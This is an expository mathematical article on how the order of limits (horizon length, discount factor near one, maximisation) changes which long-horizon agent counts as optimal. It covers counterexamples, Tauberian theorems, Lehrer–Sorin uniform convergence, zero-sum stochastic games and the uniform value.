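# Order-of-limits problems in defining optimal long-horizon agents

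## Why the order of limits changes which agent counts as optimal

In sequential decision theory, an agent acts in an environment step by step and collects a numerical reward at each step. An optimal agent collects as much reward as the environment allows. If the number of steps is known, this means the largest total reward. If the number is very large or not known in advance, theorists usually replace it with a limit. Different limits can give different answers about both how much reward is achievable and how the agent should act to get it. An order-of-limits problem occurs when performing the same operations in a different order changes the result. Such problems arise in dynamic programming (the mathematics of sequential decisions), game theory, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward.

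### The model and its two values

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. At each step the agent sees the current state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The transition probabilities for the new state depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies the agent's action, or a probability for each action, after every history of states and actions.

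A policy can depend on time, and it often should when the end time is known. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) illustrates this with basketball, where a shot from beyond half court is the right choice only in the last seconds of the game.

The horizon, n, is the number of steps over which reward counts. For a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the average over the horizon is (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n. The n-step value is the best expected average that any policy can achieve from a given starting state. Dividing by n keeps the values comparable as n grows and does not change which policy is best.

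Discounting is the other common way to score a stream of rewards. A discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value. The sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … is finite whenever the rewards are bounded, but it blows up as γ approaches 1. An agent that receives 1 at every step has a discounted sum of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Multiplying by (1−γ) brings both back to 1. The weights (1−γ)γ^t add up to one, so the scaled sum is a weighted average of the rewards, on the same scale as the n-step average. The discounted value is the best expected scaled sum that any policy can achieve. (Game theorists tend to write λ for 1−γ, so that "γ goes to one" becomes "λ goes to zero".)

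The effective horizon, a rough measure of how far ahead a discounting agent looks, is usually given as 1/(1−γ) steps. Dewanto and Gallagher recall that the unscaled discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted total for an agent that has a 1−γ chance of terminating at every step, whatever it does. Such an agent lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to a mean lifetime of 100 steps. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, instead counts the steps until half of the total discount weight has passed, which is ln 2/ln(1/γ), or about 69 steps for the same γ. The two measures grow in proportion as γ approaches 1.

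### Why anyone takes a limit

The problem usually doesn't specify n or γ. A designer often does not know an agent's lifetime, and Hutter points out that how long people are willing to let a system run may itself depend on how well it performs. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish environments with a built-in discount factor, such as an interest rate or a constant risk of breakdown, from environments where the designer adds one to keep the sums finite. An added γ is part of the solution method and does not describe the task.

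An arbitrarily chosen horizon can also be too short, because for every effective horizon some task needs a longer one. In Hutter's example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but hopeless for chess. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which sets out a mathematical model of a universal learning agent, Hutter calls the horizon the model's "only significant arbitrariness". Taking a limit would remove the need to choose a horizon if the optimal value and the optimal behaviour both converged as n grows, or as γ approaches 1.

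### Operations that do not commute

The problem is easiest to see in the fraction m/(m+n), where m and n are positive whole numbers. For any fixed m, the fraction goes to 0 as n goes to infinity, so the limit is still 0 when m then goes to infinity. Taking the limits in the opposite order gives 1. If m and n grow together, the result depends on how fast each grows relative to the other. For example, the fraction is always 1/2 if n = m and always 1/4 if n = 3m. The fraction therefore has no definite value when both m and n are infinite unless we specify how they approach infinity.

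The horizon n, the discount factor γ, and the time an agent has spent learning about an initially unknown environment can each go to a limit. Choosing the best policy means taking a maximum, which fails to commute with limits in the same way.

A designer can choose a policy before or after taking the limit as the horizon grows. Choosing before the limit means finding the best policy for each horizon, such as 10, 100, and 1,000, and then taking the limit of the average rewards those policies earn. Choosing after the limit means working out the long-run average reward of each fixed policy, and then comparing policies. The second method can give a much lower value than the first but never a higher one, because the best policy for each horizon does at least as well at that horizon as any policy fixed in advance.

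### An agent that chooses once

In one example, an agent makes a single decision, the choice of a whole number k. It then receives 0 for k steps, 1 for the next k steps, and 0 forever after. The pattern goes back to a 1992 paper by Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin. *Asymptotic properties of optimal trajectories in dynamic programming* (Sorin, Venel and Vigeral, 2010) describes that paper's example, in which an optimal agent with 2n steps to live collects n zeros and then n ones.

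With horizon n, an agent that chooses k ≤ n/2 collects all k of its ones, for an average of k/n. If it chooses a larger k, the horizon ends before it can collect them all, and it gets at most n−k ones. For every even n, the best choice is therefore k = n/2, which gives an average of 1/2, so the limit of the n-step values is 1/2.

With discounting, the ones arrive at steps k to 2k−1, and their scaled sum is

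(1−γ)(γ^k + γ^(k+1) + … + γ^(2k−1)) = γ^k − γ^(2k).

With x = γ^k, the payoff is x − x², which is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The agent should therefore pick the whole number k that brings γ^k closest to 1/2. Half the discount weight has passed by then, so the best k is Hutter's version of the effective horizon. As γ approaches 1, rounding k stops mattering and the best discounted value converges to 1/4.

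We can instead choose k after taking the limit. Any fixed k yields k units of reward in total, and k/n goes to 0 as n grows. Every option has a long-run average of 0, so the best long-run average is 0.

The same agent in the same environment therefore has three "optimal long-run values": 1/2, 1/4 and 0. The table pairs each horizon n with the discount factor whose effective horizon 1/(1−γ) equals n.

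| Horizon n | Best k | n-step value | Matching γ | Best k with discounting | Discounted value | Average over n steps if k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 7 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 69 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 693 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 6,931 | 0.25 | 0.005 |

Random termination gives an intuition for why discounting halves the value. An agent that knows it has exactly 100 steps can time the reward phase to finish on the last one, and it collects 50 units. An agent that stops with probability 1% at each step also expects 100 steps, but it cannot time the reward phase to match when it stops. If it picks k = 69, there is about an even chance that it stops before the first reward arrives, and only about one chance in four that it lasts long enough to collect them all. Its expected total is 25 units. The choice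 k = 69 suits the discounted score but does poorly over 100 known steps, where it earns an average of only 0.31 per step.

For any fixed k, though, the two scores agree in the limit. The average k/n goes to 0, and so does γ^k − γ^(2k), since both of its terms go to 1. Hardy and Littlewood proved in 1914 that if either the plain average or the discounted average of a single bounded sequence converges, the other converges to the same limit (recounted in Oliu Barton and Vigeral, 2018, *A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control*). The gap between 1/2 and 1/4 appears only because the agent picks a new k for each n or each γ.

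### The limit of the optimal policies

The problem is worse when we compare behaviour instead of numbers. In a version of the example where the agent decides as it goes, it can at each step keep waiting or start the payout, which then lasts as long as the wait did. At step 1,000, waiting is optimal for every horizon above 2,000 and for every γ above roughly 0.9993. The same holds at any other step once the horizon is long enough or γ is close enough to 1. The optimal policies therefore converge, action by action, to a policy of waiting for ever. That policy earns 0 by both scores, although each policy in the sequence earns 1/2 by the n-step score or 1/4 by the discounted one.

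Hutter gives an even starker example, with the motto "Immortal agents are lazy". The agent is rewarded only once, when it first takes a certain action, and the reward is (k−1)/k if it does so at step k. With a known lifetime of m steps, the best plan is to wait until the last step to act. As m goes to infinity, so does the best time to act, and the resulting agent never acts, although it could have had a total reward arbitrarily close to 1.

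Discounting greatly shortens the wait because the payoff is now proportional to γ^(k−1)(k−1)/k. For γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 tie exactly as the best time to act, compared with step 100 for a known lifetime of 100. But the best k still grows roughly as the square root of the effective horizon, and the limit policy as γ goes to one is again never to act. Hutter concludes more generally that the limit policy can perform very poorly whether the limit is in the lifetime or in γ. He had already warned in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) that an infinite horizon can produce undesirable results in special environments where any finite horizon works as intended.

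Smoother versions of these examples behave the same way, which suggests that the jumps from 0 to 1 and the unlimited menu of waiting times are not responsible. *On the existence of a limit value in some non expansive optimal control problems* (Quincampoix and Renault, 2009) describes a vehicle that starts at rest at position 0 on a line. The controller can accelerate but never brake, and incurs a cost of 1 per unit of time except while the vehicle is between positions 1 and 2. Since the speed never falls, the vehicle cannot spend longer between 1 and 2 than it took to reach 1, which is the choose-k trade-off again. If each unit of avoided cost counts as a unit of reward, the best average over a long known horizon tends to 1/2. Yet any single control either leaves the vehicle at 0 forever or eventually sends it past 2 for good, so its long-run average is 0.

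Oliu-Barton and Vigeral work out the discounted version of the same vehicle and find a limiting cost of 3/4, or a reward of 1/4. They also describe a variant with a continuous cost and a bounded set of positions and speeds, in which the two limits still differ. For the limits to differ, the agent must be able to go arbitrarily slowly, which requires infinitely many states. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the n-step and discounted values always have the same limit.

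### Convergence of values and convergence of policies

These examples raise two separate questions. The first is whether the optimal values converge as n grows and as γ approaches 1, and whether the two limits are the same. The second is whether a single policy achieves the limiting value, or at least comes close. Sorin and colleagues call the study of the values the asymptotic approach, and the study of policies that do well over all long horizons the uniform approach.

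In practice, the two orders of limits differ in whether the agent knows the length of its horizon. Renault's *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* associates the limit of the n-step values with a decision maker whose horizon is long and known. It associates the uniform value, which requires one policy to come close to that limit at every long horizon, with a decision maker whose horizon is long and unknown. For example, if the choose-k agent knows it has a million steps, it picks k = 500,000 and averages 1/2. If it knows only that the horizon is long, it can't guarantee any fixed positive average. The same k over a billion steps averages 0.0005.

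The optimal values can converge without any single policy achieving the limiting average. Even a policy that does achieve it need not be exactly optimal at any particular horizon. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives a small MDP with finitely many states in which the agent can alternate forever between two states, collecting 1 and 0 in turn. If it leaves for another state three or four steps before the end, it gains one extra unit. Over 103 steps the best total is 53, against 52 for alternating throughout; over 1,003 steps it is 503 against 502. The n-step values and the discounted values both converge to 1/2, and alternating forever achieves that average. Alternating forever is also exactly optimal for every γ close enough to 1. But no policy is exactly optimal at every long horizon, because the best time to leave depends on how long the horizon is.

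## When finite-horizon and discounted values have the same limit

By Hardy and Littlewood's theorem, the plain and discounted averages of any single stream of rewards agree in the limit. The choose-k agent's two limits, 1/2 and 1/4, differ only because it picks a new stream for each n and each γ. In 1992 Lehrer and Sorin found a condition under which the two limits agree even when the agent can choose its stream this way.

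### A fixed stream of rewards

Suppose the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … are bounded and nobody chooses anything. Write Aₙ for the plain average of the first n rewards (the Cesàro mean) and D_γ for the discounted average (1−γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) (the Abel mean). Neither has to converge. Each does have a lower and an upper limit, the lowest and highest levels that it keeps coming back to, at least approximately, as n grows or γ approaches 1. In the form that Oliu Barton and Vigeral quote, the Hardy–Littlewood theorem puts four numbers in order:

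lower limit of Aₙ ≤ lower limit of D_γ ≤ upper limit of D_γ ≤ upper limit of Aₙ.

If the two middle numbers are equal, then all four are. So if either average converges, the other converges to the same number.

The outer inequalities hold because the discounted average is a mixture of plain averages. Let Sₙ = nAₙ be the total of the first n rewards, so that each reward is a difference of totals, rₙ₋₁ = Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁. If we substitute this into D_γ and collect terms, Sₙ ends up with the coefficient (1−γ)(γ^(n−1) − γ^n), which equals (1−γ)²γ^(n−1). Therefore

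D_γ = the sum over n ≥ 1 of (1−γ)²nγ^(n−1) · Aₙ.

The weights are positive and add up to one. For γ = 0.99, they peak at n = 99 and n = 100, and the first ten averages account for about 0.5% of the total weight. As γ approaches 1, the weight on any fixed set of early averages vanishes. This leaves a weighted average of the late averages, which must lie within their range.

Inferring convergence of Aₙ from convergence of D_γ is harder, since D_γ is a weighted average of the Aₙ and can converge even when they oscillate. Results in this direction are called Tauberian theorems, after Alfred Tauber, who proved a similar result for convergent series (Khlopin, 2014, *On Uniform Tauberian Theorems for Dynamic Games*). The rewards need to be bounded. For the unbounded stream 1, −2, 3, −4, …, the discounted average is (1−γ)/(1+γ)², which goes to 0 as γ → 1, while the plain average alternates between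 −1/2 and values that approach 1/2.

The averages of a bounded stream can also fail to converge. Suppose a stream alternates ones and zeros in blocks of doubling length: 1, then 00, then 1111, then eight zeros, and so on. The plain average is exactly 1/3 at the end of each block of zeros. At the end of each block of ones it is 1, 5/7, 21/31, …, which tends to 2/3, so the plain average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. By the theorem, the discounted average cannot converge either, but it swings only from about 0.497 to 0.503 once γ is close to 1, because the mixture weights spread over such a wide range of n that the highs and lows nearly cancel. Someone who computed D_γ for a few values of γ could easily conclude, wrongly, that this stream has a long-run average of 1/2.

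### What changes when the agent chooses

The theorem applies to each stream separately and doesn't bound how long a stream's values take to get close to their limit. The streams available to an agent can therefore include slower and slower ones, so that no single n or γ brings the values of all of them close to their limits.

Half of the theorem still holds. A play from a starting state z is any sequence of states that the agent can bring about from z. Its discounted score is a weighted average of its plain averages over the first n steps, for n = 1, 2, and so on, and each of those is at most the n-step value vₙ(z). The discounted value v_γ(z) is therefore at most the average of the n-step values with the same weights. So when both limits exist at z, the discounted limit is at most the finite-horizon limit. For the choose-k agent, the discounted limit is 1/4 and the finite-horizon limit is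 1/2.

The inequality can be strict because the n-step values may come from a different play for each n, while a discounting agent must get every average in the mixture from the same play. For instance, with γ = 0.99 and k = 69, the running average is 0 for the first 69 steps, rises to 1/2 at step 138, and then decays. Most of the mixture's weight falls on averages well below 1/2.

Lehrer and Sorin's theorem states that the n-step values converge uniformly over starting states if and only if the discounted values do, and that the two limits are then equal. The model has an arbitrary set of states, a bounded reward for each state, and for each state a set of states the agent can move to next. The n-step values converge uniformly to a function v if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is one horizon N such that the n-step value vₙ(z) is within ε of v(z) for all n ≥ N and all starting states z.

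### Why uniform convergence is enough

Oliu-Barton and Vigeral adapted Lehrer and Sorin's proof to continuous time, following its steps closely. They use costs, whereas the account below uses rewards between 0 and 1, so the inequalities are reversed.

Suppose the n-step values converge uniformly to v. The mixture formula implies that the discounted values cannot exceed v in the limit, so we need to find plays whose discounted score comes close to v(z).

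The proof first shows that the limit value v cannot rise along a play. If the agent can get from z to z′ in s steps, it can go there and then act optimally. Over a horizon of n+s steps, the agent loses at most a share s/(n+s) of the possible total reward during the trip, and this share vanishes as n grows. So v(z) is at least v(z′).

A play from z that is nearly optimal for a long horizon n reaches some state z′ at step m, and the limit value of z′ is no higher than v(z). If n−m is still large, the agent cannot average much more than v(z) over the remaining steps. The whole play averages about v(z), so its first m steps cannot average much less. The play was chosen only for its average at step n, but bounding the errors shows that its running average is also at least v(z) − ε at every step m between εn and (1−ε)n.

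The last step is to pick a discount factor with an effective horizon of √ε · n, which puts nearly all the mixture weight on this good stretch. With ε = 0.01, for example, the effective horizon is n/10, and over 99% of the weight falls between n/100 and 99n/100. The play's discounted score is then close to v(z).

The argument needs uniform convergence at the cut because the state z′ depends on n and m. The guarantee must cover whatever state the agent is in when n−m steps remain, and convergence at each fixed state doesn't ensure that. Convergence isn't uniform in the choose-k example. With 1,000 steps, the agent picks k = 500. At step 500 it has averaged 0 and will average 1 over the remaining 500 steps, even though the long-run value of its current state is 0.

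The opposite direction starts from discounted values that converge uniformly to a function w. If vₙ(z) exceeded w(z) by more than ε at some very long horizon, a nearly optimal play for that horizon would have a last step L at which its running average was no higher than w(z) + ε/2. Every average counted from step L onwards would then be above w(z) + ε/2, and a fixed share of the horizon would remain. By the mixture formula, the state at step L would have a discounted value clearly above w(z), which is impossible because the limit value cannot rise along a play.

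Suppose instead that vₙ(z) were below w(z) by more than ε. Because rewards are bounded, the running average of any play changes slowly, so it would stay below w(z) − ε/2 throughout the last stretch of the horizon. With an effective horizon of n, the averages in that stretch have a fixed share of the mixture weight. The other long averages cannot compensate, since by the previous argument they are at most slightly above w(z). Every play from z would then have a discounted score noticeably below w(z), which contradicts the convergence of the discounted values to w.

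### Where uniformity fails

The vehicle that can accelerate but never brake is an example of the failure with real dynamics. Let t₁ and t₂ be the times when it reaches positions 1 and 2, the ends of the zone where it incurs no cost. Since it never slows down, t₂ ≤ 2t₁.

Over a horizon T, the vehicle does best to reach position 2 at time T. It then cannot reach position 1 before T/2, so its average cost is at least 1/2. With continuous discounting at rate λ, which plays the role of 1−γ, the cost is 1 − e^(−λt₁) + e^(−λt₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the times at which the vehicle reaches positions 1 and 2. If a = e^(−λt₁), this cost is at least 1 − a + a², which has a minimum of 3/4 at a = 1/2. In both cases the vehicle can get arbitrarily close to the bound by pushing briefly and then coasting. The best coasting speed is about 2/T for the horizon T and about λ/ln 2 with discounting.

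Oliu Barton and Vigeral also give the two limits for a vehicle at rest at any position x between 0 and 1. The average cost tends to (1−x)/(2−x) and the discounted cost to 1 − (1−x)^(1−x)/(2−x)^(2−x). At x = 1/2, halfway to the free zone, the limits are 1/3 and about 0.62. The difference between them tends to zero as x approaches 1.

The convergence is not uniform in the starting speed. If the vehicle starts at position 1 with a small speed s, it must eventually leave the free zone, so both limiting costs are 1. But if it coasts, it stays in the zone for time 1/s and incurs no cost while there. So for every horizon T, a starting speed of 1/T gives a T-horizon cost of 0, while the limiting cost is 1.

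The choose-k agent has the same problem after it has made its choice and received the zeros. When it has j ones still to come, the n-step value of its state is j/n for n ≥ j, which goes to 0 as n grows with j fixed. But for every n, the state with n ones to come has an n-step value of 1. Similarly, the discounted value, 1 − γ^j, goes to 0 for each j as γ approaches 1, but for every γ it is close to 1 when j is large enough.

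### Conditions that guarantee uniform convergence

With finitely many states, convergence at each state is uniform, because the largest horizon needed at any state works for all of them. Renault proves that the values converge when there are also finitely many actions. There are then only finitely many policies that depend only on the current state, and each has a discounted score that is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two different ratios can be equal at only finitely many values of γ, so one of them is the highest for all γ close enough to 1. That ratio is bounded, so it has a limit as γ approaches 1.

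With only one agent, it does not matter whether the set of actions is finite. Renault's (2011) slides *On the limit values in dynamic optimization* give an example in which the agent starts in a state that pays 0 and at each step picks a probability α of at most 1/2. It then moves with probability α to a state that pays 1 forever, and with probability α² to one that pays 0 forever. A smaller α lowers the risk of ending in the state that pays 0 forever but lengthens the expected wait. With discount factor γ, the best α is about √(1−γ), which gives a value of about 1 − 2√(1−γ). This value is 0.98 at γ = 0.9999 and converges slowly to 1 as γ approaches 1.

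Infinite state spaces need more structure. One sufficient set of conditions has three parts:

- The state space is compact. For any distance, however small, finitely many states then suffice to have one within that distance of every state.
- The reward changes continuously with the state.
- Transitions are non-expansive. For any two states z and z′ and any move from z, some move from z′ leaves the two resulting states no further apart than z and z′ were.

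Under these conditions, an agent that starts at z′ can follow any play from a nearby z without ever getting further from it than at the start. It earns nearly the same reward at every step, so the values of nearby states differ by at most a small margin that is the same for every n and γ. A finite sample of states then represents all of them, which reduces the problem to the finite case. For example, rotation around a circle by a fixed angle is non-expansive because it preserves distances. A finite state set also qualifies if we put all its states at equal distances from one another.

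The bounded version of the vehicle, with a continuous cost, shows that the third condition cannot be dropped. Its state space is compact, yet its two limits differ. A vehicle at rest at position 1 can stay there forever, but one that starts there with some speed, however small, inevitably ends up far away.

Renault (2013), in *General limit value in Dynamic Programming*, found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. The n-step values converge uniformly exactly when the set of all the value functions v₁, v₂, v₃, … is precompact. This means that for any tolerance, some finite list of functions contains one within that tolerance of each vₙ at all states at once. A precompact sequence can still fail to converge if it keeps returning to two different limits, as the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … does. Value functions can't do this, because they have only one possible uniform limit:

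v*(z) = the infimum over n of the supremum over m of vₘ,ₙ(z),

where vₘ,ₙ(z) is the best average over n steps when the agent first gets m steps that don't count. The agent uses the free steps to travel to a good state. Renault's 2011 slides sketch why the free steps make no difference when the value functions are precompact. Judged by their values at all horizons, finitely many states then represent all the states the agent can ever reach. So some fixed number of steps takes the agent to a state about as good as any of these, and over a long horizon a fixed number of steps costs almost nothing.

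The formula for v* also gives a quick test for uniform convergence. The choose-k agent can pick k = n, use its free steps to get past the zeros, and then average 1 over the n steps that count. So v* is 1 at the start. The finite-horizon and discounted limits there both differ from 1, so neither family of values can converge uniformly.

The two limits can agree without uniform convergence. Renault notes that if the agent can stay in any state, both values converge to v* at every starting state with no further assumptions. The agent goes to the best state it can reach, or one nearly as good, and stays there. A vehicle with brakes would stop between positions 1 and 2, and both its limiting costs would be 0.

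### Other ways of weighting time

Plain averaging and discounting are two of many ways to spread a total weight of one over time. Renault measures the impatience of a weighting by adding up the absolute differences between the weights of consecutive steps. Impatience is 1/n for an n-step average, from the single drop at the end, and 1−γ for discounting. For any sequence of weightings whose impatience goes to zero, the value functions converge uniformly if and only if they form a precompact set, and the limit can again only be v*. Precompactness holds for all such weightings when the state set is finite or the problem is compact and non-expansive.

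Shrinking each individual weight toward 0 is not enough. Consider a system that alternates between a state with reward 0 and a state with reward 1, where the agent has no choices to make. A weighting spread evenly over the first k odd-numbered steps has weights of 1/k, but its score is 0 or 1 for every k, depending on the starting state. Using even-numbered steps instead swaps the two scores. The impatience of these weightings stays close to 2 however large k is.

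Lehrer and Sorin's equivalence also does not extend to arbitrary pairs of weightings. Renault constructs a problem in which the n-step values converge to 1/2 at every state, but not uniformly. In the same problem, the value under a particular sequence of weightings with vanishing impatience is 1 at every state. Renault conjectured that uniform convergence of the n-step values would rule out such a disagreement, and proved it for systems in which the agent has no choices.

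### Two players with opposite interests

A zero-sum stochastic game is an MDP with two agents, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. Its value is the score that the maximising player can guarantee and the minimising player can hold them to. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that, with finitely many states and actions, the n-step and discounted values converge to the same limit. The formula for the discounted value can be more complicated than for one agent, because the best strategies may involve randomising. In one small game that Renault works out, the discounted value is 1/(1+√(1−γ)), which is not a ratio of polynomials in γ.

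Oliu Barton and Vigeral had listed the general two-player version of the uniform theorem as an open problem, which Ziliotto and Khlopin then solved independently. Ziliotto (2015), in *A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games*, uses the map that turns the values of tomorrow's states into the values of today's. If tomorrow's values change by at most δ, so do today's, and this property and a mild regularity condition are enough to prove the theorem. Khlopin first proved a continuous-time version for games in which it makes no difference which player has to announce a strategy first. Khlopin (2016), in *Tauberian theorem for value functions*, then removed that restriction and kept only the dynamic programming principle, which says that the value of a long game equals the value of playing its first part and then receiving the value of the rest.

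These theorems show that the limits agree if the values converge uniformly. In games, the values may not converge at all, even with very few states. *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value* (Vigeral, 2013) gives an example with four states, actions drawn from an interval, and continuous rewards and transitions, in which neither the n-step nor the discounted values converge. The transition probabilities oscillate infinitely often as the actions approach 0, and the values oscillate with them. According to Vigeral, the values can swing across the full range of rewards, so that one player can secure 1 at horizons of 100, 10,000 and so on, while the other can force −1 at horizons of 1,000, 100,000 and so on.

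A simpler four-state game in Renault's tutorial shows the mechanism. It gives both players the choice between safety and speed from the one-agent example. In a state that pays 0, the maximiser picks α, moves to a state that pays 1 with probability α, and gets stuck at 0 forever with probability α². In the state that pays 1, the minimiser picks β, moves back to the state that pays 0 with probability β, and gets stuck at 1 forever with probability β². Both players would like to choose a value of about √(1−γ). The minimiser can pick any β up to 1/2, but the maximiser has to choose α from 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on.

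When √(1−γ) is one of the maximiser's options, neither player has an advantage, and the value is close to 1/2. When it is twice or half the nearest option, the maximiser has to take half or double the ideal risk, and the value is close to 4/9. Both situations keep recurring as γ approaches 1, so the discounted value has no limit. A lone agent with the same restricted options would still have a limit value of 1, because being off by a factor of two lowers its value by less and less. In the game, the value depends on the ratio of the two players' losses, which does not shrink even though both losses do.

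*Zero-sum repeated games* (Ziliotto, 2013) shows that the same effect can occur without infinite action sets, in a game with seven states and two actions per player. The players see each other's actions and a public signal, but not the state. They gradually lower the risk of a move by waiting for a run of favourable signals. One player can reduce the risk to any power of 1/2, the other only to powers of 1/4. The discounted value tends to 1/2 along one sequence of discount factors and to 5/9 along another. In a related game, the n-step values also fail to converge. The result refuted Jean-François Mertens's conjecture that the limits of the discounted and n-step values exist and agree in every finite zero-sum repeated game.

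In a finite game with a hidden state from Ziliotto's 2015 paper, both limits exist from a particular known starting state, but they differ. The minimiser first chooses between two versions of the game, which favour the maximiser at different time scales. A discounting player's effective horizon never changes, so the minimiser can pick the version that gives the maximiser no advantage at that horizon, and the value tends to 1/2. With a known end date, the remaining time shrinks through every scale, so the maximiser can wait in a state that pays 1/2 until the remaining time is favourable in whichever version the minimiser picked. The maximiser then averages more than 1/2 by a fixed margin. The minimiser can also settle at the outset for a constant payoff between 1/2 and that higher average, which makes the n-step values converge to this payoff. This doesn't contradict the uniform theorem, because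 the values fail to converge from other starting states. Exchanging the players' roles reverses which limit is larger, so in games the discounted limit can also be the larger one.

Both limits still exist and agree when a single agent cannot see the state, as long as there are finitely many states, actions and signals. This follows from a result that Dinah Rosenberg, Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille proved in 2002. The agent's beliefs about the state form a compact space, but Renault points out that transitions between beliefs can be expansive under the usual distance. Renault and Xavier Venel later found a different distance under which the non-expansive argument applies.

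## One policy for every long horizon

The definition of the limit value puts "for every long horizon" before "there is a policy", so the policy can depend on the horizon, which suits an agent that knows its horizon. The uniform value reverses that order and requires one policy for every long horizon, so it suits an agent that doesn't know how long its horizon will be.

### Limit value and uniform value

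For a number v to be the limit value or the uniform value at a starting state, there must be, for every tolerance ε > 0, an N with the following property:

- Limit value: for every n ≥ N, there is a policy that averages at least v − ε over n steps.
- Uniform value: there is a policy that, for every n ≥ N, averages at least v − ε over n steps.

In both cases, no policy may average more than v + ε over n steps once n ≥ N.

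A uniform value is always a limit value, because the same policy will do for every n. To see how far apart the two notions can be, write Aₙ(π) for the expected average of a policy π over n steps. The n-step value vₙ is the best such average, so Aₙ(π) ≤ vₙ for every n, and the same inequality holds between their lower limits. Since vₙ does not depend on π, we can then take the best policy on the left:

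supremum over π of the lower limit of Aₙ(π) ≤ lower limit of vₙ ≤ upper limit of vₙ.

The supremum is the highest long-run average that the agent can guarantee, or at least approach, without knowing its horizon. A limit value exists when the lower and upper limits of vₙ are equal, and a uniform value exists when the supremum also equals them. For the choose-k agent, the supremum is 0 and both limits are 1/2, so a limit value exists but a uniform value does not.

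### A speed chosen once

Renault gives an example in which the guaranteed average is 0 although the state space is compact and the reward changes continuously. The agent's only decision is its speed y, between 0 and 1. It then starts at position 0 and moves right by y at every step until it reaches position 1, where it stays. The reward is 1 between positions 1/3 and 2/3, 0 outside the wider strip from 1/4 to 3/4, and varies continuously in between.

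With a horizon of n steps, the agent can choose the speed y = 2/(3(n−1)), which brings it to position 2/3 at the last step. It then spends at least half of its steps between 1/3 and 2/3, so every n-step value is at least 1/2. For n = 1,001, this speed is 1/1500, and the agent is in that range for the last 501 steps. If the reward rises and falls linearly at the edges of the strip, a slightly higher speed is better, and the n-step values tend to about 0.574.

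Any fixed speed y eventually does badly. If y = 0, the agent never reaches the strip. If y > 0, it leaves the strip after about 3/(4y) steps and earns nothing afterwards, so its long-run average reward is 0. For example, at y = 1/1500 it collects at most 751 units of reward, which is less than 0.001 per step over a million steps.

The transitions in this example are smooth but not non-expansive, because two agents with slightly different speeds drift apart. The n-step values also fail to converge uniformly, as with the vehicle that cannot brake.

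### Why uniform convergence is not enough

Lehrer and Sorin proved that if the values converge uniformly, the finite-horizon and discounted limits agree. In 1987, Jean-François Mertens asked whether uniform convergence also guarantees a uniform value. A result by Sorin and colleagues gives some reason to hope so. It shows that, under uniform convergence, every nearly optimal play for a long horizon keeps its running average close to the limit value from the end of an opening stretch until the horizon. Such a play would be nearly as good if it stopped early, but the result does not guarantee how well it would do if it continued past its planned end.

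When a plan ends, the agent can make a new one from whatever state it has reached. This works if the limit value is the same at every state. Uniform convergence then gives a single N such that the agent can average within ε of the limit value over N steps from any state, and it can repeat such plans forever. If the limit value varies, each plan may leave the agent in a state with a slightly lower limit value than the one before. Longer plans make these drops less frequent, but a longer plan may also start with a longer stretch of little or no reward.

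*Asymptotic properties in dynamic programming* (Monderer and Sorin, 1993) and *Discounting versus Averaging in Dynamic Programming* (Lehrer and Monderer, 1994) show that the answer to Mertens's question is no. Their counterexamples are trees in which every branch goes on forever. The agent starts at the root and chooses a branch as it goes.

The same failure occurs for an agent that runs projects. The agent has a reward level q, which starts at 1. At any step it can drop its current project and start a new one of any size k = 2, 3, 4, …, which multiplies q by 1 − 1/k. The new project gives no reward during a set-up phase of (k−1)! steps, then q per step until it is k! steps old, and nothing after that.

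If the agent knows it has 10! steps (about 3.6 million), it can run one project of size 10. Set-up takes a tenth of the time and the pay level is 0.9, so the average is 0.81. With 100! steps and a project of size 100, the average is about 0.98. For a horizon between k! and (k+1)!, the agent either repeats projects of size k, if a few are enough to fill the time, or starts a single one of size k+1. The better choice falls short of the agent's current pay level by a share of at most about 1/√k. This bound holds from every state because the agent can always drop what it is doing. Since the agent can also never earn more than q per step, the n-step values converge uniformly, and each state's limit value is its pay level.

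Without a known horizon, the agent has to keep starting projects. Suppose that it works through the sizes in order. After starting sizes 2 to k, its pay level is

(1/2)(2/3)(3/4)…((k−1)/k) = 1/k,

which goes to 0. Skipping sizes doesn't help. If the agent goes straight from size 10 to size 12, the set-up phase lasts 11! steps, about ten times as long as everything before it, and the running average falls below 0.1. It could first repeat size 10 ten times to build up a reserve, but this would multiply its pay level by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

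No other policy can keep its running average above a positive constant either. Suppose one did, with the average above some c > 0 from some step on. Any project larger than k has a set-up phase of at least k! steps, so before that phase ends the agent must already have collected at least c·k! units from projects of size k or less. Without a project of size k, it would need about ck smaller ones, which together cut its pay level by at least a fixed share. Nearly all of these would have to be recent, since for large k, k! far exceeds whatever the agent earned before any given date. Such cuts can therefore happen only finitely often if the pay level stays above c. So the agent must run a project of every sufficiently large size, but the factors 1 − 1/k over all large k multiply to 0, which brings the pay level below c and contradicts the assumption. The limit value at the start is 1 and the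 guaranteed average is 0, the largest gap possible with rewards between 0 and 1.

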